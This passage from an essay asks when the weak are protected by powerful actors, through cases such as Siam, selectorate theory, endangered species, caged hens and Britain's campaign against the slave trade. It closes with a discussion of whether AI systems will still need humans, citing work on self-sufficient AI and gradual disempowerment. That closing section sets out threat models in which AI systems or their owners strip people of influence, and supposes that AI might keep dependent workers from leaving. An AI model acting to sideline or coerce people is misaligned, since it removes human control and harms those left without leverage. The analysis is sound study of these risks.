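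Kersmo's *When the Weak Survives Taking Advantage of Rivalry Between Stronger Opponents?* applies a two-round duel model to the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), a party with its own army in northern Ethiopia. Before 1991, the TPLF fought the Ethiopian government alongside Eritrean rebels. It then led Ethiopia's ruling coalition, and from 1998 it used the federal government's resources against Eritrea. Ethiopia and Eritrea made peace in 2018, and two years later their armies fought the TPLF together. Kersmo rated the TPLF's chances of survival as extremely low while that peace lasted.

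The TPLF held out for two years before signing a peace agreement with the Ethiopian government in November 2022. Like Jones at 50 percent, it could still do a lot of damage. Tigray's civilians were in a much weaker position. Estimates of the war's death toll run into the hundreds of thousands, and many of the dead were civilians who died from hunger or lack of medical care.

### Rivals who block each other

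A bystander may also be safe because neither rival will let the other have it. In the 1890s, France ruled Vietnam and Cambodia, to the east of Siam (now Thailand), and Britain ruled Burma, to the west. French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok in 1893, and France took Siam's land east of the Mekong. Britain did not want a French army any closer to Burma and India. In January 1896 the two powers agreed that neither would send troops into the Chao Phraya valley, the centre of Siam, without the other's consent.

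Britain and France could each veto an invasion of the Chao Phraya valley by the other, and Siam never became a colony. The veto was only part of the reason, because Siam also had a capable government and a rice trade that British merchants valued. The veto covered only the valley, and Siam gave up its western Cambodian provinces to France in 1907 and four Malay states to Britain in 1909.

Rivals can often escape a deadlock by dividing what they were quarrelling over. Russia, Prussia and Austria each wanted to stop the others from growing stronger at Poland's expense. In 1772 they settled this by each taking part of Poland, and two more partitions had eliminated the Polish state by 1795.

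A veto can also block aid. In 2014 the United Nations Security Council authorised aid convoys to enter Syria through four border crossings without the Syrian government's permission. China and Syria's ally Russia vetoed proposals to renew this arrangement in December 2019 and July 2020. Western members had to accept weaker versions to keep any crossings open, and by mid-July 2020 only one remained. Convoys kept using it, so the vetoes reduced the aid without ending it. Medical supplies for the north-east, which had come through a crossing from Iraq, became much harder to deliver.

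In both cases, the veto kept things as they were. The people of the Chao Phraya valley already had a country of their own and wanted to keep it, while the Syrians already had too little food and medicine. Deadlock therefore helps bystanders who are doing well more than those who need help. Deadlock also stops only actions that require the other side's consent. Russia didn't need a Security Council vote to begin bombing Syria in 2015.

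### Benefits meant for someone else

Rulers sometimes help bystanders by accident when they build things for the people whose support they need. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, explain when this should happen. In their selectorate theory, the selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing a country's leader. The winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

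Suppose a leader of 100 people has 120 coins to spend. A water system would use up all the money and be worth 3 coins to each resident. If he needs 20 supporters, he can give them 6 coins each, which they prefer to the water, and the other 80 people get nothing. If he needs 60, he can give them only 2 coins each, so a challenger who promised the water system would win them over. He builds it himself to keep them, and the 40 people he doesn't need also get water worth 3 coins to each of them.

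The size of the selectorate affects how much the leader must give his supporters to keep them. In a party with a million members where the leader needs only a thousand, a supporter who backs a challenger can't count on a place in the new coalition, because the challenger has so many others to choose from. The leader can therefore give his supporters fairly little and keep the rest.

In a 2003 book, the theory's inventors reported that countries with larger coalitions had better health, more literacy and more civil liberties. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious flaw in their statistics. Countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies, so the effect of coalition size is hard to separate from the effects of democracy's other features. The book's method attributed any shared effect to coalition size. When Clarke and Stone corrected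 this, 28 of 70 results were no longer statistically significant and another five reversed direction. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions added nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy was more than four times too high.

In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of their method but not the conclusion. They ran new tests without the flaw and found that coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) built a better measure, which generally explained government policy better than eight common measures of regime type did. These results make the theory more credible, although they come from the theory's own inventors.

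The theory is harder to apply to dictatorships. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* points out that many have no formal rules that matter for replacing a leader, so it is unclear who belongs to the selectorate or the coalition. A government must also be able to do what its supporters want. *Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons* argues that a large coalition does less for the environment where the state is too weak to plan and carry out policy.

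For bystanders, the most important objection is that leaders with large coalitions may provide club goods, which many people share but outsiders can't use, instead of public goods. *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision* (Arena and Nicoletti 2014) shows that the theory's core assumptions don't clearly predict public goods. In the water example, the leader could lay pipes only in his 60 supporters' streets. If this cost 72 coins, he would have 48 left to give them, so they would prefer it to a system for everyone. Southern states did much the same with their segregated schools.

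A vaccination campaign is harder to confine in this way, because a child who is immune to measles doesn't pass it on to a neighbour, whoever the neighbour's parents support. Measles immunity was also one of the few outcomes for which Clarke and Stone thought the flawed method had understated the effect of coalition size. But most tests of the theory use national figures, such as literacy rates, that combine supporters and outsiders, so they are poor evidence of how much reaches people the leader doesn't need.

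Any benefits that reach these parties may not last. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita found in *Political Life Cycles* that the longer leaders stay in power, the fewer public goods and freedoms they provide and the larger the share of private rewards in what they give out. According to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, leaders may respond to the threat of revolt by outsiders with more public goods or with less freedom to organise, depending partly on where their revenue comes from. A true bystander can't revolt, so it gives leaders no reason to do either.

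### States that compete for factories

Competition can harm bystanders as well as benefit them. American states compete for factories, and critics have long feared a "race to the bottom" in which each state weakens its pollution rules to attract them.

Suppose a factory is worth 10 coins to whichever state gets it. A smoke filter would cost the owner 3 coins and prevent 7 coins of harm, 2 to people in the state and 5 to people across the border. A state with no competitors can insist on the filter and still get the factory. If another state offers to take the factory without a filter, a state that insists on one loses 10 coins to save its residents 2, so both states drop the requirement. A state would still insist on the filter if the smoke did 12 coins of harm to its own residents. The harm across the border doesn't affect its choice in any of these cases.

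In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration gave states more control over environmental policy. A strong race to the bottom should then have increased pollution. The economists John List and Shelby Gerking found no such increase in a study published in 2000, and in 2003 Daniel Millimet found that industry's spending on pollution control had risen by more than expected.

Other studies looked at how strictly states enforced their rules. Neal Woods, a political scientist, found in 2006 that, as the critics feared, states eased their enforcement of surface-mining rules when they enforced them more strictly than competing states did. David Konisky found a year later that states responded to their competitors' enforcement of clean air, clean water and hazardous waste laws, but by tightening their own enforcement as well as easing it. Federal law sets minimum standards for much of this pollution,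 so none of these studies shows how far states would loosen their rules without those minimums.

There is better evidence that states let pollution cross their borders. The economist Hilary Sigman found in 2005 that rivers were about 4 percent more polluted downstream of states that ran their own water permits. Power companies also built taller chimneys, which made the air nearby cleaner by carrying the smoke further away. The United States had two chimneys over 500 feet tall in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985.

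The fear of a general race to the bottom looks exaggerated, probably because voters object to dirty air and water where they live. People downwind can't vote in the state that sends them the smoke, but they can at least ask their own state to sue. Fish in a polluted river depend entirely on whether people care about them.

### When a bystander has something worth taking

Suppose two kings are at war, and an unarmed people live in a valley with gold worth 50 coins. Sending soldiers there would cost either king 60 coins because it would weaken his front line, so both leave the valley alone. When the war ends, the cost falls to 5 coins and the winner takes the gold.

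The valley may not even be safe during the war. If the enemy could use the gold to buy weapons, a king who takes it gains 50 coins and denies his enemy the same 50. Taking the gold is then worth 100 coins to him, twice what it would be worth without the rivalry, so he sends the soldiers at once.

Britain had a similar motive when it occupied Iceland in May 1940. Iceland was neutral and had no army, but Britain feared that Germany would use it as a base. The Icelandic government protested but could do nothing more. Icelanders still fared better than most Europeans during the war, and the foreign troops brought plenty of work. Britain wanted the island for its location and had nothing to gain by mistreating its people.

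A deadlock would protect the valley for longer, but only until the kings found a way to divide the gold. They might also leave the valley alone if each had his own reasons to uphold a rule against taking other people's property.

Spillovers protect the valley least, because a king can take its gold to pay for the roads he builds for his supporters. Having to please more supporters may even make him more eager to take it. The Cherokee in the south-eastern United States could once bargain with Britain, France and Spain, which all wanted allies in the region. By the 1820s those rivals had gone, and at the end of the decade prospectors found gold on Cherokee land. Georgia's government, which answered to a large electorate of white men, divided the land into farms and gold lots in 1832 and gave them to white Georgians by lottery. The Supreme Court ruled that year that Georgia's laws had no force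 in Cherokee territory, but Georgia ignored the ruling. In 1838 soldiers forced out most of the 16,000 or so Cherokee who remained in the region, and by a common estimate about 4,000 of them died.

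## Animals: protection that rests on human concern

Animals can't vote, buy things, bargain or strike, and a hen can't find out that another farm gives its birds more room. Some can bite or trample crops, but none can win better treatment from a government or a company by threatening to withhold something. If animals have lasting protection, it must come from something other than their own leverage. People have little practical need for most wild animals, need farmed animals a great deal, and needed working horses until engines replaced them.

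### Wild animals

In 1963, biologists counted 417 nesting pairs of bald eagles in the United States outside Alaska. A survey in 2018 and 2019 estimated more than 71,000. Much of this recovery was due to a 1972 ban on most uses of DDT, a pesticide that thinned the eagles' eggshells, and to the Endangered Species Act of 1973. The Act makes it illegal to kill or harm a listed animal, forbids federal agencies from putting a listed species' survival at risk, and lets any citizen sue to enforce it.

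More than 1,600 American species of animals and plants are on the list, and about 99 percent of the species ever listed still exist. Some would have survived without the law. Noah Greenwald and three other conservationists estimated in 2019 that it had prevented about 291 extinctions. Far fewer species have recovered enough to come off the list.

The Endangered Species Act requires the government to ignore cost when it decides which species to list, but Congress has not always ignored cost itself. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee to save the snail darter, a fish about three inches long. Congress responded by creating a committee that could exempt projects from the Act. The committee refused to exempt the dam, partly because it was a poor investment even with most of the money already spent. In 1979 Congress exempted it anyway, in a spending bill.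 The snail darter survived. Biologists had moved some to other rivers, and they later found more elsewhere.

The law has sometimes held even when the economic losses were much greater. After the government listed the northern spotted owl in 1990, logging on federal land in the Pacific Northwest fell by more than 80 percent, and thousands of people lost their jobs. Environmental groups had sued to enforce the rules, which Congress never fully overrode.

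Politicians are still trying to narrow the Act. In 2025 the US government proposed to stop counting habitat destruction as harm. The campaign page *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill* opposes a bill that would take the Mexican wolf off the list. Congress took a different wolf population off the list in 2011, after ranchers complained about lost livestock.

Federal and state agencies spend about $1.2 billion a year on listed species. About half goes to salmon and steelhead trout, which people also like to catch and eat. The Virginia fringed mountain snail received $100 in 2020.

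Whales gained protection from many countries at once. For years the whaling nations shared a single annual quota in the Antarctic, so each fleet hurried to kill whales before its rivals did. Whalers killed nearly 3 million whales in the twentieth century. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season, and the United States threatened to close its fishing grounds to countries that continued. An earlier ban on hunting humpbacks helped the western South Atlantic population recover from about 450 in the 1950s to about 25,000.

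By 1982, petroleum and vegetable oils had replaced whale oil, so most countries gave up little by voting for the ban. Countries that still had whalers were less willing. Norway hunts under a formal objection to the ban, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling.

Conservation has slowed extinction but not stopped it. Friederike Bolam and colleagues estimated in 2020 that it had prevented between 28 and 48 bird and mammal extinctions since 1993, while about 15 bird and mammal species died out. In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature classed 48,646 of the 172,620 species it had assessed as threatened. Scientists haven't assessed most species, and many probably disappear before anyone has named them.

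### Farmed animals

Farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, and perhaps 100 billion fish. Farms depend entirely on these animals, but a farmer who needs a productive barn doesn't need any particular hen to do well.

Suppose a barn can hold 10,000 loose hens that lay 300 eggs a year each, or 20,000 caged hens that lay 280 each. Each caged hen is worse off and lays fewer eggs, but the farmer gets 5.6 million eggs a year from the building instead of 3 million. On many American farms a caged hen has 67 square inches of floor, less than the area of a sheet of writing paper.

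Competition then spreads the cages. The first farmer to install them can undercut the others, who have to follow or find customers willing to pay more. Once they all have cages, the price of eggs falls to match the lower cost of production, so shoppers pay less, but the farmers are no richer than before and the hens have less room.

Breeding has made some animals worse off too. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta raised chickens of a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same feed. At eight weeks, the older breed weighed 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2 kilograms. Fast-growing chickens often have trouble walking, but farmers keep them because they turn feed into meat cheaply.

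Many shoppers who dislike cages still buy eggs from caged hens, which isn't necessarily hypocritical. Suppose a town has 100 shoppers, each of whom eats the eggs of one hen, and cage-free eggs cost each shopper $5 more a year. Each shopper would pay 10 cents a year to keep any one hen out of a cage. If a shopper switches on her own, she pays $5 to free one hen, which is worth only 10 cents to her, so she buys the cheaper eggs. If the town bans cages, she still pays $5, but all 100 hens are freed, which is worth $10 to her, so she votes for the ban. She would vote against it if cage-free eggs cost her $12 more.

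Something like this probably happened in California in 2018. More than 7.5 million people, or 63 percent of voters, voted for Proposition 12, a law against closely confining farm animals, according to Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded*. Far fewer had been paying extra for meat from animals that weren't closely confined.

### Setting brands against each other

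Most shoppers couldn't name an egg farm, but they know the restaurant chains that buy the eggs. Campaign groups such as The Humane League therefore ask a chain to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. If the chain refuses, they use protests and advertisements to tell its customers about the cages. If it agrees, they move on to a competitor.

Suppose cage-free eggs would cost a burger chain $10 million a year, while a campaign would drive away customers worth $15 million. The chain agrees to switch. Campaigners then turn to a rival chain, which might lose $20 million by refusing because its customers now have a cage-free alternative. Rivalry helps the hens because the chains depend on some customers who care about hens and can eat elsewhere. If both chains refused, neither would give those customers a cage-free option.

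McDonald's promised in 2015 that its American restaurants would use only cage-free eggs within ten years, and more than 200 other companies made similar promises over the next two years or so. McDonald's finished early, in 2024. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, reported in 2025 that companies worldwide had kept about nine in ten of the cage-free promises that had come due.

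That count gives a small hotel group the same weight as a national supermarket, and several of the largest American supermarkets fell short. Kroger, for example, replaced its goal of selling only cage-free eggs by 2025 with a goal of about 70 percent by 2030. An egg is a small part of the price of a breakfast sandwich, so a restaurant can absorb the extra cost. But a supermarket sells cage-free eggs by the carton, next to cheaper ones, to people comparing prices.

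The share of American hens kept outside cages rose from about 12 percent in 2016 to about 40 percent in early 2025. Over the same period, several states banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, so company promises explain only part of the increase.

### The working horse

People used horses for thousands of years, and for most of that time economic growth created more work for them. The historian Matthew Lowenstein, who takes their history as a warning about AI, describes early predictions that canals, railways and bicycles would make horses useless. Railways replaced horses on long routes, but also made transport so cheap that people shipped far more goods, which horses had to haul to and from the stations.

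Suppose a town sends 100 wagonloads a year to a distant city, and each takes a team of horses ten days, or 1,000 days of work in all. After a railway opens, each load needs only two days of hauling, one at each end. But the town now ships 1,000 loads, so the teams work 2,000 days. Railway companies also bought horses to move wagons where there was no track.

Once lorries could also do the last two days of hauling, more trade no longer meant more work for horses. The number of horses and similar animals in the United States peaked at over 25 million around 1920 and fell to about 3 million by the 1960s. The decline took decades because farms first needed better roads, along with tractors and combine harvesters that could do the field work.

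Around 1915, roughly a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules. As Lowenstein points out, people are still fond of horses, but not enough to keep using that much land to feed them. Farmers bred fewer foals and sold many of the older animals for slaughter, often for pet food.

A smaller population doesn't mean each horse is worse off. City horses often led miserable lives when people needed them most. Henry Bergh founded the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals in 1866 partly because he had seen drivers beat their horses in the street. A riding horse today probably lives better than most cab horses did, but only as long as its owner can afford to keep it.

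Ranchers in the American West also didn't need wild horses, and they wanted the grass the horses ate. In 1971, after thousands of schoolchildren wrote letters, Congress voted unanimously to protect the horses. The herds outgrew the land set aside for them, and the government now keeps more than 60,000 of the animals in corrals and pastures. This costs about $100 million a year, compared with about $100 for the mountain snail.

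### How concern reaches an animal

All these protections depend on people who care about animals and have the power to vote, spend money or sue. Courts rarely recognize animals as having legal claims of their own. In 2022 New York's highest court rejected a petition to free Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo, because the right not to be held unlawfully belongs to human beings. In 1992 the US Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over endangered animals abroad because the conservationists who brought it had no definite plans to go and see the animals, and so had not shown an injury to themselves.

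Protection therefore tends to go to the animals that attract human attention. The economists Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman found in 1996 that American spending on endangered species depended more on an animal's size, and on whether it was a mammal or bird, than on how close it was to extinction. The federal humane slaughter law protects pigs and cattle, but the government doesn't apply it to chickens, which make up more than 90% of the land animals Americans slaughter.

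Human concern is a source of protection for animals separate from need, even though it usually works through people's leverage over politicians and businesses. Politicians need voters and restaurants need customers, so they listen to people who care about hens. But those people get little from the hens in return, so need doesn't explain why they care. If they lost interest, the politicians and restaurants would have no reason of their own to keep protecting the hens.

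This protection can also last. The bald eagle and the humpback whale have had legal protection for more than half a century, although people could have made money from harming them or their habitats. These cases count against the claim that the powerful protect only those they need. But protection has been weakest where it would cost the most, and attempts to end the caging of farmed animals are a good test of how much people will pay.

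### Cages in 2026

California's Proposition 12 bans the sale of pork, veal and eggs from farms that confine animals so tightly that they can't turn around or stretch their limbs. Farms in other states must also meet its standards to sell in California. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023.

Pork producers then asked Congress to override it. On 30 April 2026, the House of Representatives passed a farm bill that would have done so (Moynihan, *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*, 2026), but the Senate's agriculture committee rejected the override by 11 votes to 10 (AG Information Network of the West, *Senate committee rejects Prop 12 farm bill language*, 2026). The compromise that negotiators reached in December also leaves it out, though both chambers still have to vote on the package (Farm Policy News, *Farm Bill Deal Reached*, 2026). Humane World Action Fund counts this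 as the fifth failed attempt in Congress since 2008 to override such state laws (*Major victory for farmed animals*, 2026).

Some opponents of the override were farmers. Joe Maxwell, a hog farmer in Missouri, told Moynihan that he gets about 5 percent more for the pigs he sells in California and could lose that market. Humane World Action Fund, which campaigned against the override, says more than 5,300 farmers and producers opposed it. Voters passed the law out of concern for animals, but it has given farmers who meet its standards a financial reason to defend it.

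The courts have been less predictable:

- In July, a judge dismissed most of the claims that Triumph Foods, a pork company, had brought against Proposition 12 but let the rest go ahead, according to Neeley (2026), in *Prop 12 lawsuit survives key ruling*.
- In October, a judge refused to dismiss the federal government's lawsuit against California's egg law but let the state appeal at once, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*.
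- Another judge threw out a similar federal lawsuit against Michigan, as CBS News reports in *Judge tosses Trump administration's lawsuit over Michigan's cage-free egg production*.
- In November, a judge struck down Arizona's cage-free rule after rejecting the state agriculture department's claim to broad authority, as Fischer (2026) reports in *Judge axes Arizona's cage-free egg rule*.

In the European Union, about 1.4 million people signed a petition to end the caging of farmed animals. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, promised in 2021 to propose a ban by the end of 2023, then missed the deadline. On 25 November 2026 an EU court ruled that the Commission had broken the rules by not publishing a new timetable. But the ruling doesn't require the Commission to ban cages, or even to propose a ban, as The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission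 to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) explains.

A leaked Commission draft would give existing egg farms 12 years to get rid of their cages, possibly until 2040, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026). About 135 million hens, or 34.5 percent of the EU's flock, were in cages in 2025. The draft would also end the routine killing of male chicks after five years. FarmingUK expected the Commission to present the proposal on 9 December, and reported that the UK was considering a ban on cages from 2032. The Commission has promised new rules for pigs by July 2027, but its plans leave out ducks and rabbits, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026).

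The Commission estimates that the changes would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg. If farmers passed all of it on, someone who eats 200 eggs a year would pay 60 cents more, so the cost to shoppers can't explain a 12-year wait. But a farmer who has just paid for a building full of cages could lose a great deal, and is much more likely to lobby than a shopper who would pay an extra 60 cents. So the total cost of a protection can matter less than who has to pay it.

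### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain's sixty-year effort to end the Atlantic slave trade suggests that concern can protect the weak even when doing so is expensive. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic, and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar with slave labour. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in Britain's colonies. Meanwhile, the government bribed, pressured and sometimes forced other countries to stop.

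Kaufmann and Pape (1999) estimate in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that the campaign cost Britain an average of 1.78 percent of its national income a year between 1808 and 1867. About 5,000 British people also died, mainly from disease on naval patrols off West Africa. By comparison, between 1975 and 1996 rich countries gave an average of 0.23 percent of national income in foreign aid that recipients didn't have to spend on the donor's goods. Norway, the most generous, gave about 0.81 percent.

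Government spending was only a small part of the cost. The navy, diplomats and courts cost 0.05 percent of national income, and compensation to slave owners cost 0.09 percent. Most of the rest came from business that British merchants gave up and from higher sugar prices. The estimate therefore depends on how much of that business they would have kept and how well they did in other trades. But even if the true cost was a third lower, it was still higher than Norway's aid.

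Kaufmann and Pape argue that British people expected these costs. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers signed a petition against the slave trade in 1789 even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. The £20 million that Parliament promised slave owners in 1833 was a shocking sum at the time, and people expected it to raise taxes by 4 percent for ten years.

At the peak of Britain's campaign against the slave trade, around 1850, more than 14 percent of the navy's fleet was on patrol, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but they reduced the trade only modestly until Brazil, the largest remaining market, outlawed it in 1850. Britain had fought a short war with Brazil that year, and Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the trade.

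### Why Britain paid so much

By the mid-eighteenth century most British people thought slavery was wrong, but few acted against it before the 1780s. The campaign against slavery got its core support from Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England. According to Kaufmann and Pape, the Dissenters saw slavery as one of several connected evils for which God would punish England. They wanted above all to reform their own country, and they thought the financial cost unimportant compared with the danger to their souls.

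The Dissenters were also in a good position to bargain. Their three largest churches included only about 3.5 percent of the adult population in 1807 and 6 percent by the mid-1830s. But British politics was closely balanced, and in 1832 Dissenters and other opponents of slavery gave the Whigs their margin of victory. In return they demanded freedom for the slaves in the colonies. Kaufmann and Pape call such a deal a "saintly logroll", in which a party that needs a few more votes takes up the moral cause of the people who can supply them. Rivalry between British parties therefore helped people in Jamaica who had no vote in Britain, because the parties needed the support of a group that made demands on their behalf.

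Paying slave owners weakened their opposition, although the people they had enslaved got no payment. Enslaved people also did more to win their own freedom than any animal can. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his freedom, published a widely read account of his life in 1789. In Jamaica, as many as 60,000 slaves joined a revolt that began in December 1831, and fear of another revolt helped persuade Parliament to abolish slavery. Concern for the enslaved was therefore only part of the reason for emancipation. It explains more of the naval campaign, since captives on a Brazilian slave ship had no way to threaten Britain.

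Kaufmann and Pape chose this campaign because it was the most expensive they could find, and they know of no other clear case on the same scale. It shows that concern can overcome very high costs, but the lack of similar cases suggests that this is rare. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that people are "virtually never" willing to pay so much purely for the sake of foreigners.

The same share of American national income today would be roughly $500 billion a year, about 400 times what government agencies spend on endangered species. Agency budgets understate what conservation costs, because they leave out what loggers and landowners give up, but the gap is too large to be explained by that omission. Many people dislike keeping hens in cages, as the vote in California showed, but few seem to believe that their own salvation depends on how hens are treated, or would change parties over it. No party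 therefore needs their votes as badly as the Whigs needed the votes of the Dissenters.

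## Would AI systems depend on humans?

In late 2026, AI systems are legally somebody's property, and they run on chips that people make, in data centres that people build. Their dependence on people could end in two ways, each of which would leave different people exposed.

If a company or government owned AI systems that could do the work of its employees, officials and soldiers, it would have little need for most other people. Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that running Amazon or launching a coup takes many willing people, and that AI could remove this limit on what a small group can do. The owners might still need technicians to keep their machines running.

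Alternatively, AI systems might need nobody. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, calls AI "self-sufficient" if it could run its own mines, power plants and chip factories and keep expanding even if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI might reach that point. Its owners would then be no more protected by being needed than anyone else.

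AI systems could depend on humans to many different degrees. Cotra asks whether an AI civilisation could get by with a thousand unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow instructions. Timothy Lee, a technology journalist, thinks it would take tens of millions. Even that is only about 1 percent of humanity, and those people might not do well either. AI systems that needed them badly would have a reason to stop them from leaving, as lords had with serfs.

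### What people still supply

AI systems already do much of the work of building better AI. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes more than 90 percent of the company's code, according to The Decoder. But Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people still typically made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plans.

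That division of labour is shifting. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of Claude's judgement about what to do next at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

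People could keep their jobs and still lose their leverage. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which is essential for growth, from "supplementary" work, which is not. If AI could do all valuable work and computing power kept expanding, machines would take over every bottleneck task, though people might keep some supplementary ones. Wages would settle at the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income would fall towards zero. Growth would come from adding computers, so wages would no longer rise with it (Fortune, 2026).

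The essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* argues that lorry drivers can stop a whole economy by striking, but little happens if every podcaster and fitness instructor strikes. In the citizen's game, a person can have a good job while L, the loss she can impose by withdrawing, is close to zero. Total employment is therefore a poor guide to leverage, and it is more useful to track jobs in ports, power stations, farms and freight.

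Companies also need customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the US economy, and that consumers have money mainly because they can do useful work. Companies could still let wages disappear, because no firm gains by keeping wages up for the sake of demand. A firm that pays its workers an extra $100 might get $1 of it back in sales.

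The economy could also carry on without selling much to the public. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, expect owners to trade land, energy, computing and robots with one another. A mine can sell copper to a robot maker, which sells robots to a data centre, which sells computing to the mine. The owners' own ambitions, such as settling Mars, would be enough to sustain this trade.

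Governments need people's money too. Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes raised only 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. People supply most of the rest through taxes on what they earn and buy. If wages shrank and AI profits soared, governments would become more like oil states. The paper *Position* (2026) urges governments to tax AI use before they lose their reason to look after citizens. The tax would pay for that care, but it would also speed up the shift to relying on AI for revenue.

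Rulers also depend on soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or stand aside while a crowd takes the palace. Automated weapons and surveillance could remove both dangers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and possibly cheaper. Drones haven't replaced large armies in Ukraine, so rulers may still need soldiers for some time. That need would end when machines can hold ground, resupply and make repairs without human crews.

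AI systems may depend on people most for physical work. Goldman Sachs estimated in late 2026 that data-centre projects had raised American construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend. Factories worldwide had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but most repeat a narrow set of movements. Humanoid robots are more flexible but much rarer. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported that one had picked and packed parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. Factory workers can deal with the other 4 percent, but a self-sufficient AI system would have to do so without human help.

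Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. They disagree mainly about three things:

- **Bodies.** Cotra thinks robots mostly lack good enough brains, which are improving fast. Lee points to hands, batteries and repairs, since a robot whose elbow motor fails every week isn't worth much.
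- **Unwritten knowledge.** Lee suspects that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the textbooks. Cotra expects companies to train AI on these skills because chips are so profitable, and expects AI to work out the rest by trial and error.
- **Other routes.** Cotra thinks very intelligent systems might skip humanoid robots altogether and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

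Lee's best evidence is a delivery robot that seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw it six years earlier but still hasn't done so. It shows how slowly a physical business can grow when people do the engineering, but it is weaker evidence about a time when AI does much of that work.

People also supply training data. They write the text that models learn from, set them tasks and grade their answers. Models need less of this help where a computer can check the result, as with a formal proof, and more of it for physical skills. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that even the sensors needed to record what a human hand feels don't really exist yet. But data gives people less lasting leverage than work does, because bread runs out if bakers stop baking, while a model keeps what it has learned if experts stop teaching it.

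Finally, AI systems need people for legal authority, because they can't own a data centre, sign a binding contract or pass a law. *How to Count AIs* (2026) uses this dependence to answer fears of disempowerment, saying that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), however, argues that people could keep all these rights while the real decisions are made elsewhere. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement to save time, people get less practice at judging, and eventually they can no longer contest the machines' decisions.

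### Two arguments from lost need

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humanity could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Its main premises are:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them by voting and buying, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost all of these roles.
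3. Companies and states that keep using people will lose to those that don't.
4. As people become less necessary, they lose both kinds of influence.
5. The losses spread, because companies that have replaced their workers can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could be permanent. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but no longer decide anything important. In the worse one, machines outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

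Drago and Laine argue that powerful actors invest in people because people bring them money or can affect their hold on power. On their account, when AI replaces workers, people no longer bring in that money. Schools, wages and welfare then bring no return, so the powerful stop paying for them, and people without an income find it hard to demand anything.

Drago and Laine's first premise is too strong. Britain's campaign against the slave trade and the laws that protect eagles show that people sometimes pay to help those who bring them nothing. The premise also gives the powerful two reasons to care, and AI directly removes only one of them, because voters without jobs can still throw out a government. Drago and Laine largely accept this. They cite Norway, a strong democracy before it found oil, and Oman, where the threat of revolt helped produce generous welfare. But they expect AI surveillance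 and cheap armed drones to greatly reduce the threat of revolt, which makes their argument strongest for dictatorships.

### Would votes and property be enough?

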